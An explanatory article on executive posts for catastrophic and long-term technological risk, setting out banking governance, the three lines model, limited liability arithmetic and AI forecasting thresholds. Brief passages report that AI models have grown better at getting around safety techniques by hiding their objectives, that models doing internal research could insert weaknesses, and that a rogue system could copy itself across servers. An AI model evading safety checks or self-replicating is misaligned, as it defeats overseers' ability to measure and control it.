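# Chief-level roles for existential and long-term technological risk in organisations

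## How organisations divide responsibility for risk

A chief-level role for existential or long-term technological risk is a senior executive post whose holder works mainly on the danger that an organisation's technology will do catastrophic harm to the outside world. The idea draws on corporate governance and risk management, especially in banking, and is now applied mainly to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). It raises the question of whether one senior person should be responsible for this risk, or whether the chief executive, the board and the managers who build the technology should be. An executive whose main job is to work on this risk is a dedicated officer, whatever their title. Very few posts have a title that refers to this risk, and most of the examples are similar roles, such as heads of safety at AI companies and chief risk officers at banks.

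An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Business writers also use the phrase for anything that might bankrupt a company. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers very large harm to society, with existential risk as the extreme case. A long-term technological risk is a risk that a technology will cause serious harm, possibly years after the decisions that cause or allow it. The people who made those decisions may have left the organisation by then.

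Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from these models.

### Boards, chief executives and executive teams

Bank supervisors have set out in unusual detail who in a company should decide what. Under *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the board of directors has ultimate responsibility for strategy, key appointments and risk management. The board chooses the chief executive and decides how much risk the bank may take. It may delegate work to committees of directors, typically an audit committee and a risk committee, but it remains responsible for that work.

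The chief executive runs the organisation's operations. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who check companies' controls from the inside, the chief executive is usually the focal point for communication between management and the board. Below the chief executive, an executive team manages research, products, finance and other functions day to day, within the strategy and limits that the board has approved. These executives should report bad news to the board as well as good. The Basel Committee's list of what to report includes breaches of risk limits, failures of internal controls and issues raised by whistleblowers.

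Executives normally decide when a product goes on sale, while the board decides how much risk the company will accept in selling products. In practice the division is less clear, because non-executive directors work part-time and, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Much of risk management exists to give these directors another source of information.

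### Risk owners, risk appetite and enterprise risk management

A risk owner is the manager who runs the activity that creates a risk and who must keep that risk within limits. In a bank, the head of a lending business owns the risk that borrowers will default. Specialists may measure that risk or raise concerns about it, but they do not own it.

A bank's risk limits are based on its board's risk appetite, which the Basel Committee defines as the total level and types of risk the bank is willing to take, decided in advance, to achieve its objectives. The board approves a written statement of this appetite, and the bank turns it into numerical limits for each business. For example, a bank might cap its lending to property developers at a fraction of its capital. The statement also covers risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputational damage and misconduct.

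A bank's risk appetite has to stay within what the Basel Committee calls its risk capacity, the most risk it can bear given its capital, its controls and its regulators' constraints. This limit makes sense for a bank because losses reduce its own capital first. It works poorly for a technology that could kill people who have never dealt with the company, because most of the loss would fall on others and the board couldn't tell from a balance sheet how much is too much. The board can still set an appetite for such harm, but it needs another measure.

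Separate departments once dealt with insurance, credit or safety on their own. Enterprise risk management is the attempt to handle all of an organisation's risks together. The IIA's *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026, define it as a coordinated set of activities, rather than a single function, in which people across the organisation identify, assess, manage, monitor and report on risks.

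Many organisations do this only in part, and few look far ahead. *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports a survey of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders by the accountancy body AICPA & CIMA and North Carolina State University. Only 29% had formally stated a risk appetite in the context of strategic planning, and 22% said that their risk processes explicitly got leaders to think about risks five to ten years away. Respondents were describing their own organisations, so the true figures may well be lower. The 22% figure is more relevant to long-term technological risk, because an organisation can have a complete risk process that looks only a year ahead.

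### The chief risk officer

The chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who oversees how an organisation identifies, measures and limits its risks. By most accounts, James Lam was the first to hold the title, at the finance company GE Capital in 1993. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, writes that Lam modelled the role on the chief information officer, and that the following decade brought much discussion of the role and a number of appointments at large companies. Power also describes how the new officers competed for precedence with internal auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers.

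After the accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrain corporate wrongdoing and excessive risk-taking. Many commercial banks responded by appointing CROs, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), the abstract of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin. Kim Pernell, another sociologist, told the University of Toronto that chief executives made these appointments to show that they were complying with the law and taking risk seriously. Pernell's research suggests that the new officers did not reduce risk at first.

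Having a chief risk officer (CRO) was already common among financial institutions before the 2008 financial crisis, and afterwards it became close to a rule. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform law that followed the crisis, required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to designate a CRO and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee of the board, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Deloitte's 2010 *Global risk management survey* covered 131 financial institutions, and 86% of them had a CRO or an equivalent. The share was 73% in 2008 and 65% in 2002, according to the National Law Review's *Financial Institutions Further Embracing Enterprise Risk Management*.

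Those early percentages probably overstate how established the post was, since "or equivalent" can cover many different jobs. Rossi, a former risk officer interviewed by the Smith Brain Trust (2017), recalls that many large American banks had no CRO in 2004, and that each bank with one had its own view of the job.

Regulators have since made the job more uniform. The PRA Rulebook's *Risk control*, guidance from the UK's financial regulators in its version of August 2014, treats banks and insurers in the FTSE 100 share index as the sort of firm that should have a CRO. Under it, the officer should:

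- answer to the board for the oversight of risk management across the whole firm;
- make sure that the data behind the firm's risk assessments are good enough, and challenge its risk systems and controls;
- report to the board on how the firm's exposures compare with its risk appetite, and challenge any strategy or plan that would exceed it;
- see that directors get adequate risk information, analysis and training;
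- oversee and validate what the firm tells outsiders about its risks;
- give advice on risk when the firm sets its pay policy.

To do this, the officer needs full independence from the business units, enough authority and resources, and access to any part of the firm that can affect its risks. The board or one of its committees approves the officer's pay, and nobody can remove the officer without the board's approval.

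The Basel guidelines are similar but go further in places. The CRO turns the board's risk appetite into limits and takes part in strategic planning and decisions about new products, but should not manage any business that earns revenue or also serve as, for example, chief financial officer. The CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. If the CRO loses the job, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The UK guidance is a little looser about the reporting line. The officer is accountable to the board but also reports, for operational purposes, to the chief executive, the finance chief or another executive director.

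A list of duties doesn't show what kind of person does the job well. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (Mikes) studied the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis, using surveys and more than fifty interviews. Some were mainly occupied with satisfying regulators. Eight had real influence on strategy. Four of these had built elaborate models that gave a risk-adjusted figure for each business's performance, and had the political skill to get those figures taken seriously. The other four distrusted such numbers. They relied on long experience of what can go wrong, often visited the lower levels of the bank, and brought what they knew to senior management. The sample is small, and an influential risk officer doesn't necessarily make a bank safer. But an officer for existential risk has no record of past losses on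 which to base a model, and would presumably have to work more like the second group.

EY and IIF's *Global bank risk management survey* (2026) lists the spread of AI among the emerging risks that are reordering bank chief risk officers' priorities. One respondent suggested that the job had become that of a "chief uncertainty officer".

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual description of how organisations divide responsibility for risk. Managers are responsible for risks, a separate function monitors and challenges how they handle them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board on whether risk management works as described.

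Suppose an AI company wants to sell access to a new model, and early tests suggest the model could help a user break into computer networks. The managers who develop and sell the model are the first line, and they own the risk. In Schuett's version for AI companies, responsibility starts with the research lead or product manager and runs up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Although they also want to ship the product, these people have to work out how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, and then reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model further on carefully chosen data or by offering it only through an interface the company controls.

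The second line consists of specialists who help the first line and challenge its decisions. In this case they would be the CRO's team, with support from lawyers. They may have written the testing procedure, and they now check whether the tests were hard enough, whether the results support the managers' conclusions, and whether the remaining risk fits the appetite that the board has set. If they are unconvinced, the CRO can take the matter to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Under the Basel guidelines, a bank that lacks adequate risk management processes for a new product should delay the product until it has them. Even if the CRO's team raises no objection, the managers who release the model still own the risk that it does harm.

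Internal audit is the third line, and it takes no part in the release decision. Its staff check whether the others followed company policy, for example whether anyone ran the prescribed tests and whether the CRO's team saw the unfavourable results. They may also look for loopholes in the policy itself. They report to the board's audit committee, so an executive who dislikes the findings cannot suppress them. The board hears from the managers, the CRO and the auditors, and can change the risk appetite, change the policy or replace the executives.

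A dedicated officer would most naturally sit in the second line. The weakness of that position is that only internal audit is independent of management. In its 2020 text, the IIA accepted that a CRO may report directly to the board, but held that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions.

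### Doubts about the model

The model's origin is uncertain, but Schuett traces the first explicit mention to 2003, probably in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model spread after the 2008 crisis. The IIA published its own version in 2013, dropped the word "defence" from the name in 2020, and issued a new statement in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged. The model is widely adopted, at least on paper. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs followed it.

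Practitioners have many complaints about the three lines model. FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body run by financial firms, credits the model with focusing attention on checks and balances but also links it to siloed knowledge, disputed accountability and excessive duplication. Some large firms have added a control office between the first and second lines, nicknamed "line 1.5", which can blur responsibility further. Schuett cites critics who say that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the people they monitor, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Both problems seem worse in an AI company, where the people who best understand a new AI model are usually the ones who built it.

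Norman Marks, a veteran commentator on risk and audit, doubts that the lines can be kept separate at all. The 2026 wording has the second line providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Marks prefers this to earlier talk of overseeing the first line, but objects that it now fits half the company. An information security team, for example, runs its own controls and advises everyone else on theirs, so it seems to belong in both lines. Marks cannot name a decision by a board or senior management that the new version would change. That criticism is too strong for a company that has never settled who owns a given risk. One of Schuett's three arguments that the model could reduce harm is that it would expose such gaps, for instance where two teams each wrongly assume that the other is handling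 a risk. Schuett concedes that, without public data, we can only speculate about how often such gaps lead to incidents at AI companies.

There is little evidence that the model reduces harm. Schuett looked for good studies of its effectiveness and found none, partly because researchers cannot run controlled trials on company structures and partly because each firm applies the model differently. The closest findings cover only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey measured perceptions of risk, and the companies faced mostly ordinary risks.

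## What an officer for existential and long-term technological risk would be responsible for

### Risk to the organisation and risk from it

A dedicated officer would be responsible for protecting the world from risks the company creates, whereas an executive who handles existential risk in the business sense protects the company from outside threats. Dixon, in *Why every company now needs a Chief Geopolitical Officer*, a 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, warns of "financial, competitive and existential risks" in this business sense. The examples include the forced sale that TikTok faced in the United States and the $25.5 billion that BP wrote off after Russia invaded Ukraine.

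Companies mostly manage risk under definitions that refer to their own aims. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. COSO, an American body that publishes a rival framework, defines it as the possibility that events will affect strategy and business objectives, according to the University of the West Indies' *Risk Terms & Definitions*. Product-safety engineers instead use ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people.

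*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes the stages of its process from ISO 31000 but prioritises Guide 51 for the content, because the main aim with frontier AI is to protect human life. It also sets aside two responses that ISO 31000 permits, transferring a risk and accepting it, because neither reduces harm. For example, an AI company that buys insurance against lawsuits over its model reduces its own risk but not the risk to everyone else.

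Human rights lawyers have argued over the same problem for longer. Fasterling (2016), in *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management*, distinguishes a company's "social risk", the damage people with a grievance could do to its value, from the harm the company might do to people's rights. Fasterling argues that the two call for different work at every step, from identifying risks to measuring and reducing them. A manager of social risk looks for people with leverage over the company. This approach gives little weight to villagers downstream of a mine who have no lawyer or press coverage, even if they stand to suffer most, and none to people not yet born, who have no leverage.

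Fasterling's argument is conceptual, and the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is more permissive. It allows companies to handle harm to others within enterprise risk management, provided they look beyond material risks to themselves. Fasterling thinks this can work only if respect for human rights becomes a corporate goal that determines strategy. A company with a dangerous technology seems able to take the same approach. If its board makes avoiding catastrophic harm one of its objectives, such harm counts as a risk even under ISO 31000.

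Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which the company filed before selling shares to the public, shows how an ordinary list of business risks presents catastrophic harm as a threat to the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic also has to explain why a shareholder should care. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business".

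Securities law requires that kind of explanation, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, thinks the company plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Either way, a board that relied only on the prospectus would know a lot about the risks to the company but little about the risks to anyone else.

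The two jobs largely overlap for moderate harms. A company that injures a few hundred customers can expect lawsuits, fines and lost sales, so its CRO will try to prevent such injuries. The jobs overlap less once the harm exceeds what the company could pay for.

### Limited liability and the company's accounts

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts, so people who win a lawsuit against the company can normally collect only from its assets. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Friedman (2025) explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that victims bear whatever the company cannot pay, and that the company has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond the amount it can pay.

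Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $5 billion from a project, and the project has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

| | Company's own accounts | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the project | $5bn | $5bn |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $100bn | $50tn |
| Expected loss at 0.1% | $0.1bn | $50bn |
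| Expected result | gain of $4.9bn | loss of $45bn |

If only its own gains and losses count, the company should go ahead. It would still break even if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, because 5% of the $100 billion it could lose equals the $5 billion it stands to gain. For the world as a whole, the break-even point is 0.01%. At any probability between the two, the project makes the company a profit on average but leaves the world worse off. The table leaves out benefits to customers and others, but at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, these would have to exceed $45 billion for the project to be worthwhile for the world.

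The same arithmetic discourages spending on safety. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe to 0.05% would reduce the expected harm to the world by $25 billion, but the company's own expected loss by only $50 million. If the safeguard cost $60 million, a finance director who looked only at the company's accounts would reject it.

These figures are invented, but a catastrophe really could cost far more than a company owns. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, which would roughly pay for the damage from Katrina or for less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic. Insurance may not make up the difference, as Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity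 to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A company can also lower the limit on its losses. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) describes how large businesses put dangerous operations into subsidiaries with little capital, take out the profits as dividends, and abandon the subsidiary if something goes wrong. No general US law requires companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. LoPucki expects AI developers and virus laboratories to be among the businesses that could not pay for the damage they cause.

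The usual defence of limited liability is that people would be afraid to buy a single share if it could cost them their life savings. Verstein, in *Incorporating Responsibility*, thinks the critics and the defenders are both clearly right. LoPucki would keep the protection for ordinary shareholders and remove it for those who control a company. That might stop the abuse of subsidiaries, but it wouldn't help much in the example, because no plausible group of controlling shareholders has $50 trillion.

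Other proposals would spread the cost more widely. Friedman proposes that all frontier AI companies share the damages that one of them cannot pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Both plans would give companies a reason to be careful before a disaster, but they could not compensate anyone after human extinction, when nobody would be left to sue, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out.

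In this example, an executive whose job is to protect the company's value has almost no financial reason to object to the project. A CRO could correctly report an expected loss of $0.1 billion, well within the company's risk appetite. A dedicated officer would also have to give the board the $50 billion figure. The directors could still reject the project for other reasons, since they would be among the victims of a global catastrophe and may care about other people anyway. In practice, no one knows the probability of such a catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point.

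### The officer's duties

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Applied to catastrophic harm, those stages suggest most of the job. The officer would:

- Keep a register of catastrophic scenarios. For an AI developer, most entries would fall into three groups that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes as common: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the models themselves. Each entry should trace the steps from a company decision to the harm and name the risk owner.
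- Propose thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and ask the board to approve them before anyone is under pressure to release a product. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an example, in which thresholds for matters such as chemical and biological weapons correspond to required measures for security and deployment.
- Require a risk assessment before any decision that is hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, using a new model inside the company or releasing it.
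- Specify what safeguards must achieve, and check the evidence that they work. The engineers would still design and run them.
- Prepare for incidents. The plan should settle who can shut a system down at three in the morning and whom they must tell, and staff should rehearse it.
- Report to the board on the largest risks, on thresholds that the company is close to crossing, and on disagreements with other executives.
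- Give regulators accurate information about dangers and incidents, and bring their concerns back to the company.

The register needs its own way of ranking risks because ranking them by cost to the company would put many in the wrong order. Under the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Shift's online edition), companies should judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone could remedy it. By that standard, human extinction ranks first even if its probability is low, though the officer would still have to consider probability when deciding where to spend money.

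Filling in the register would probably be the hardest part. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier AI, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. An officer's register could therefore look thorough and still omit the scenario that matters.

Thresholds have a similar weakness, because they depend on measurements that may fail. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". The officer's report to the board should therefore include both the test results and how far the officer trusts the tests.

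The decision to use a model internally also needs an assessment. According to Nolan's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved in that work could introduce weaknesses into later models before any customer had used it.

Long-term risks require better records than most companies keep. If a harm might appear ten years after a decision, the risk register should show who accepted the risk, what they knew and when someone must review it. Otherwise the risk will have no owner once those people leave.

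Few companies have given anyone this job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored AI developers' published policies, found only one dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer's duties include approving certain training and deployment decisions.

### What the officer should not own

The managers who build and sell a technology must remain the owners of its risks in the register, because if the officer owned them, the managers would come to treat safety as another department's problem. The board should set the risk appetite, so that the officer does not decide alone how much danger the public must bear. The officer also must not have revenue targets.

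Internal audit should remain separate from the officer's role, because its work would include checking whether the officer had kept the register honestly and carried out the assessments.

The CRO can keep ordinary business risks, such as exchange rates, fraud and customers who don't pay, so that the officer can focus on existential and long-term technological risk. Lobbying should stay with the government affairs team for the same reason, and because a regulator is less likely to trust safety information from someone who is also trying to weaken a bill.

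### How the post differs from similar titles

Suppose thieves copy a powerful AI model. The chief information security officer, who protects the organisation's systems and data, has to find out how they got in and stop it happening again. The CRO estimates the lost sales and legal costs. A dedicated officer would assess how the thieves could use the model to harm other people, and would have asked before the theft whether the organisation could protect such a model at all. The dedicated officer and the security officer would work closely together, but the security officer's job covers only one of the ways a technology can do harm.

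Chief resilience officers help an organisation survive disruption. Alam (2024), in *Now Hiring*, describes someone who works across all business units with one goal, "to make the organization stronger". Panda, Gonzales Rocha and colleagues, in *The Case for Hiring a Chief Resilience Officer*, name CrowdStrike, Goldman Sachs, Novo Nordisk and Allianz as companies that have created the role, and present resilience as a way to protect revenue. An officer could succeed in this role even if the company caused a disaster that harmed everyone else, as long as the company itself recovered quickly.

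More organisations have someone doing this work than use the title. *There's a New Sheriff in Town* (2026), published by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that 45.4% of organisations had a dedicated person who ran a resilience programme and reported directly to the board. The BCI benefits if the profession grows, and its respondents may come from organisations that take resilience unusually seriously.

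A chief geopolitical officer also monitors risks from outside the company, but on the company's behalf. *The Chief Geopolitical Officer* (2024), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, lists geopolitical risks to businesses, including operational, financial and reputational damage and loss of access to markets. The World Economic Forum's *Global companies need to build geopolitical muscle* (2026) reports that fewer than one in five of the companies interviewed had a dedicated geopolitics or international affairs unit, while more than half placed the work within government or corporate affairs.

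The chief AI officer promotes the use of AI and coordinates AI projects, so the post has more in common with a head of product than with a risk officer. A chief responsible AI officer is much closer to a dedicated officer. Trindel, who holds that post at the software company Workday, describes the task in *The Rise of the C‑Suite Role AI-First Companies Can't Ignore* as building systems that perform well and deserve people's trust. That includes harm to outsiders, although work on responsible AI usually concentrates on problems such as bias and privacy in products already on sale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft 25% for its Chief Responsible AI Officer because the post "might be equivalent" to an executive risk officer. That would depend on whether the officer's duties cover catastrophic risk.

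Chief sustainability officers are the closest equivalent outside technology, in that they deal with harm a company does to the outside world, often over decades. But according to Dixon, the title emerged when environmental concerns became material risks to business. A post created for that reason can easily go back to protecting the company, and a dedicated officer would face the same pressure.

### The proposal for a chief AI risk officer

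In 2025 the consultant Charles Cresson Wood proposed a chief artificial intelligence risk officer, or CAIRO, on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology. The proposal is his own, not ISACA policy. Wood makes the case at greater length in *The Urgent Need for a Chief Artificial Intelligence Risk Officer (CAIRO)* (2025).

The chief AI officer, in Wood's account, takes the short-term view and wants to get systems into use. The CAIRO would take the long-term view, train executives and directors, propose policies, and plan for AI systems behaving in ways that nobody authorised. Wood's examples include a rogue system that copies itself to many internet servers, and an industry in which most firms rely on the same AI model, so that one fault could disrupt them all at once and perhaps cause widespread power cuts. Wood thinks existing specialists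 are too busy for this work and generally know too little about AI. The CAIRO would not be an auditor or an outside contractor, and could work part-time in a small organisation.

Wood would have the two officers report to different executives. The chief AI officer might report to the head of information technology or operations, and the CAIRO to the chief legal officer or the CRO. Wood bases this on experience with security and privacy officers who reported to the chief information officer and often had their concerns overridden for the sake of profit. This argument is plausible, but Wood's attempt to link mixed responsibilities to failed AI projects is weak. The ISACA post gives a failure rate of about 85%, while the longer article says that firms cancel or abandon 30–50% of projects. Neither figure is evidence that the projects failed because one person was responsible for both promoting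 AI and controlling its risks, and a failed project may not have harmed anyone.

The CAIRO's role is narrower than a dedicated officer's because it covers only AI, and much of the work concerns the employer's own exposure, such as legal penalties, insurance and hidden flaws in AI-written software. It would also rank lower, since a CAIRO who reports to the CRO is further from the board than the CRO of a large bank. The role is very broad in other ways, as Wood would add staff retraining, corporate culture and changes in the supply chain, which could easily leave little time for catastrophic risks.

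### Four test cases

An organisation needs a full post if its own work could cause catastrophic harm to outsiders and its managers regularly make decisions that raise or lower the chance of that harm. If it faces a serious long-term technological risk that it did not create, the chief risk officer can usually handle that risk. An organisation in neither position needs no special post.

A frontier AI company meets the test for a full post. Its managers repeatedly decide whether to train, use and release models whose abilities they cannot fully predict, and the worst outcomes would cost far more than the company is worth. A CRO could take on the job, but it would compete for time with lawsuits, financial controls and, at a company like Anthropic, the demands of a stock market listing.

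A company that makes DNA to order for laboratories might receive an order for parts of a dangerous virus, and failing to notice could contribute to a pandemic. Such a company may have fifty employees and no chief risk officer. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a small firm can usually have simpler processes than a large one, but if it could do severe harm, its measures must match that severity. By that reasoning, the company should have a senior person whose main job is to decide which sequences and customers need checking and make sure the checks work. This person's title matters less and could be "head of biosecurity". They might have one assistant and a risk register with only five entries.

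A bank has a different problem, which is that someone may one day break its encryption. Dixon notes in *Is your cybersecurity ready to take the quantum leap?* that thieves could steal data that now seems secure and decrypt it later with quantum methods. If customer records must stay secret for ten years and new encryption takes five years to install, the bank has to start at least fifteen years before anyone can break the old encryption. This is a long-term technological risk, but the bank does not build quantum computers and cannot influence when they arrive. The security chief should be responsible for replacing the encryption, and the CRO should set the deadline and report progress to the board. The main danger is that a risk process covering only the next year will never include this problem, so the board should write the longer horizon into the CRO's duties.

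A retailer that buys a customer-service chatbot and a stock-forecasting tool does not need an officer for existential and long-term technological risk. The tools might leak personal data or order too much stock, and existing managers can deal with both. In CRN's *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture argues that every organisation should make one executive responsible for AI risk. Whelan accepts that this could be the security chief, and suggests drawing on leaders who already handle risk, such as the general counsel. Accenture has a commercial interest because it sells advice on AI risk, but naming an existing executive would cost a retailer very little. A retailer would need the specialist officer if it started to build powerful models of its own, as Amazon, which began as an online bookshop, has done.

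## How the role relates to strategic foresight

A bank that needs fifteen years to protect its records from quantum computers has to act on a forecast. An AI company is in the same position if its safeguards take longer to build than its models. Strategic foresight is structured work on possible futures, and it can supply a dedicated officer with the raw material for such decisions. Foresight teams mostly rely on four methods:

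- Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change, for example in research papers, patents and incident reports. Practitioners call such a sign a signal.
- Scenario planning means writing several different but coherent accounts of how the future might unfold, and asking how today's plans would fare in each.
- Forecasting puts a probability or a range of dates on a specific event, so that people can check later how accurate the forecast was.
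- An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people track because it should change before the event itself happens.

In its first year of foresight work, the OECD's expert group on AI futures identified, analysed and ranked more than 100 possible future benefits, risks and policy priorities (OECD, 2025). It also developed scenarios, which the OECD used in a meeting on how governments might manage AI. A company with a list like that would still have to decide which items to act on, who would do the work and by when.

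Strategic foresight widens the set of futures that an organisation considers, and risk management assigns limits and actions to some of them. A foresight team has to explore ideas that will mostly turn out wrong, and it would soon stop if every idea created a new obligation for a colleague. A risk manager, by contrast, needs a short list of risks with a named person responsible for each. The dedicated officer doesn't have to run the foresight team, but should be able to commission work from it and should decide which of its scenarios go into the risk register.

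Urgent problems tend to crowd out long-range ones. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI policy executive, Ball (2026) describes the rush, which some people called "Black October", to fix critical software flaws that AI systems had found. Ball expects more emergencies to follow, one after another. An officer who also runs the response to each emergency will have little time for long-range problems.

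### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what the organisation will do about it. To act on a forecast, the organisation needs a signal, a scenario, an indicator, a threshold, a named owner and a prepared action.

Suppose staff at an AI company notice that new models are getting better at hacking exercises, which is the signal. They write a scenario in which criminals steal the company's next model and use it to shut down hospital computers. Their indicator is the longest hacking task that the company's models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

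The company also needs a threshold for stronger protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, which commonly include such thresholds. The company could borrow one from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The template's threshold is a model that can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company using the template must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

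The head of security would be responsible for building that protection. The plan is to start on an agreed date and, if the protection isn't ready in time, to keep training below the threshold until it is.

Now add some invented numbers. The company's best model can do one-hour tasks, and the length doubles every four months. Reaching eight hours takes three doublings, so the forecast is 12 months. The new security takes 18 months to build. Even if work starts today, the company will have to wait six months at the threshold. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time:

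| Doubling time | Model reaches threshold in | Wait for security if work starts today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | none |
| 8 months | 24 months | none, with 6 months to spare |

The head of security should start today unless the doubling time is longer than six months. If it is four months, the work should already have begun. Eighteen months is then four and a half doublings, and a model that far short of eight hours can do tasks of only about 21 minutes. The company therefore needs a 21-minute threshold for starting work on the safeguard, as well as the eight-hour threshold for having it finished. If its policy contains only the eight-hour threshold, the company will discover the problem when it is already 18 months behind.

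The tests might also underestimate the model. If the company allows for this by holding training at four hours instead of eight, it loses one doubling, and the wait grows from six months to ten. The board could shorten the wait by paying for more engineers, or use the time to train models that are weaker at hacking. It should choose before the model is nearly ready and a rival has just released a better one.

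The head of research probably knows the 12-month figure and the head of security the 18-month figure, but neither has much reason to compare the two. A dedicated officer would record both figures together in the risk register and report the gap to the board.

### The forecasting measure in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, forecasts of this kind have become part of AI regulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to society. A company that signs it must have a safety framework that divides each main risk into measurable tiers, based mostly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

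Measure 1.1 then requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and work with other AI developers. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Other measures require it to make its best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model goes on sale, and to act if a risk that is acceptable today is likely to become unacceptable soon. The Code also covers who in the company is responsible for each risk.

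These rules cover many of the steps between a forecast and a decision, but they omit the comparison that mattered most in the example. Measure 1.1 requires a company to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and to estimate when it will reach the next tier, but not to estimate how long the safeguards will take to build. The company must also review its framework at least once a year, taking into account how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. That period is too short to prompt work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. A dedicated officer could fix both problems by estimating how long each safeguard will take to build and looking at least as far ahead as the longest of those estimates.

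The Code could make companies better forecasters over time. When a company sets a safety margin, it must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. If its models reached the last two tiers earlier than it predicted, it should start work on the next safeguard sooner. The European Commission's AI Office receives each framework unredacted, so it can compare a company's old estimates with what happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules, by demanding information or recalling a model, apply from 2 August 2026.

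The companies that signed the Code meet regularly with the AI Office. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises their meeting of 17 July 2026, where the AI Office explained how data on the way people use a model after release can help companies assess its risks. The same data could improve the estimates under Measure 1.1, though the summary doesn't mention those estimates.

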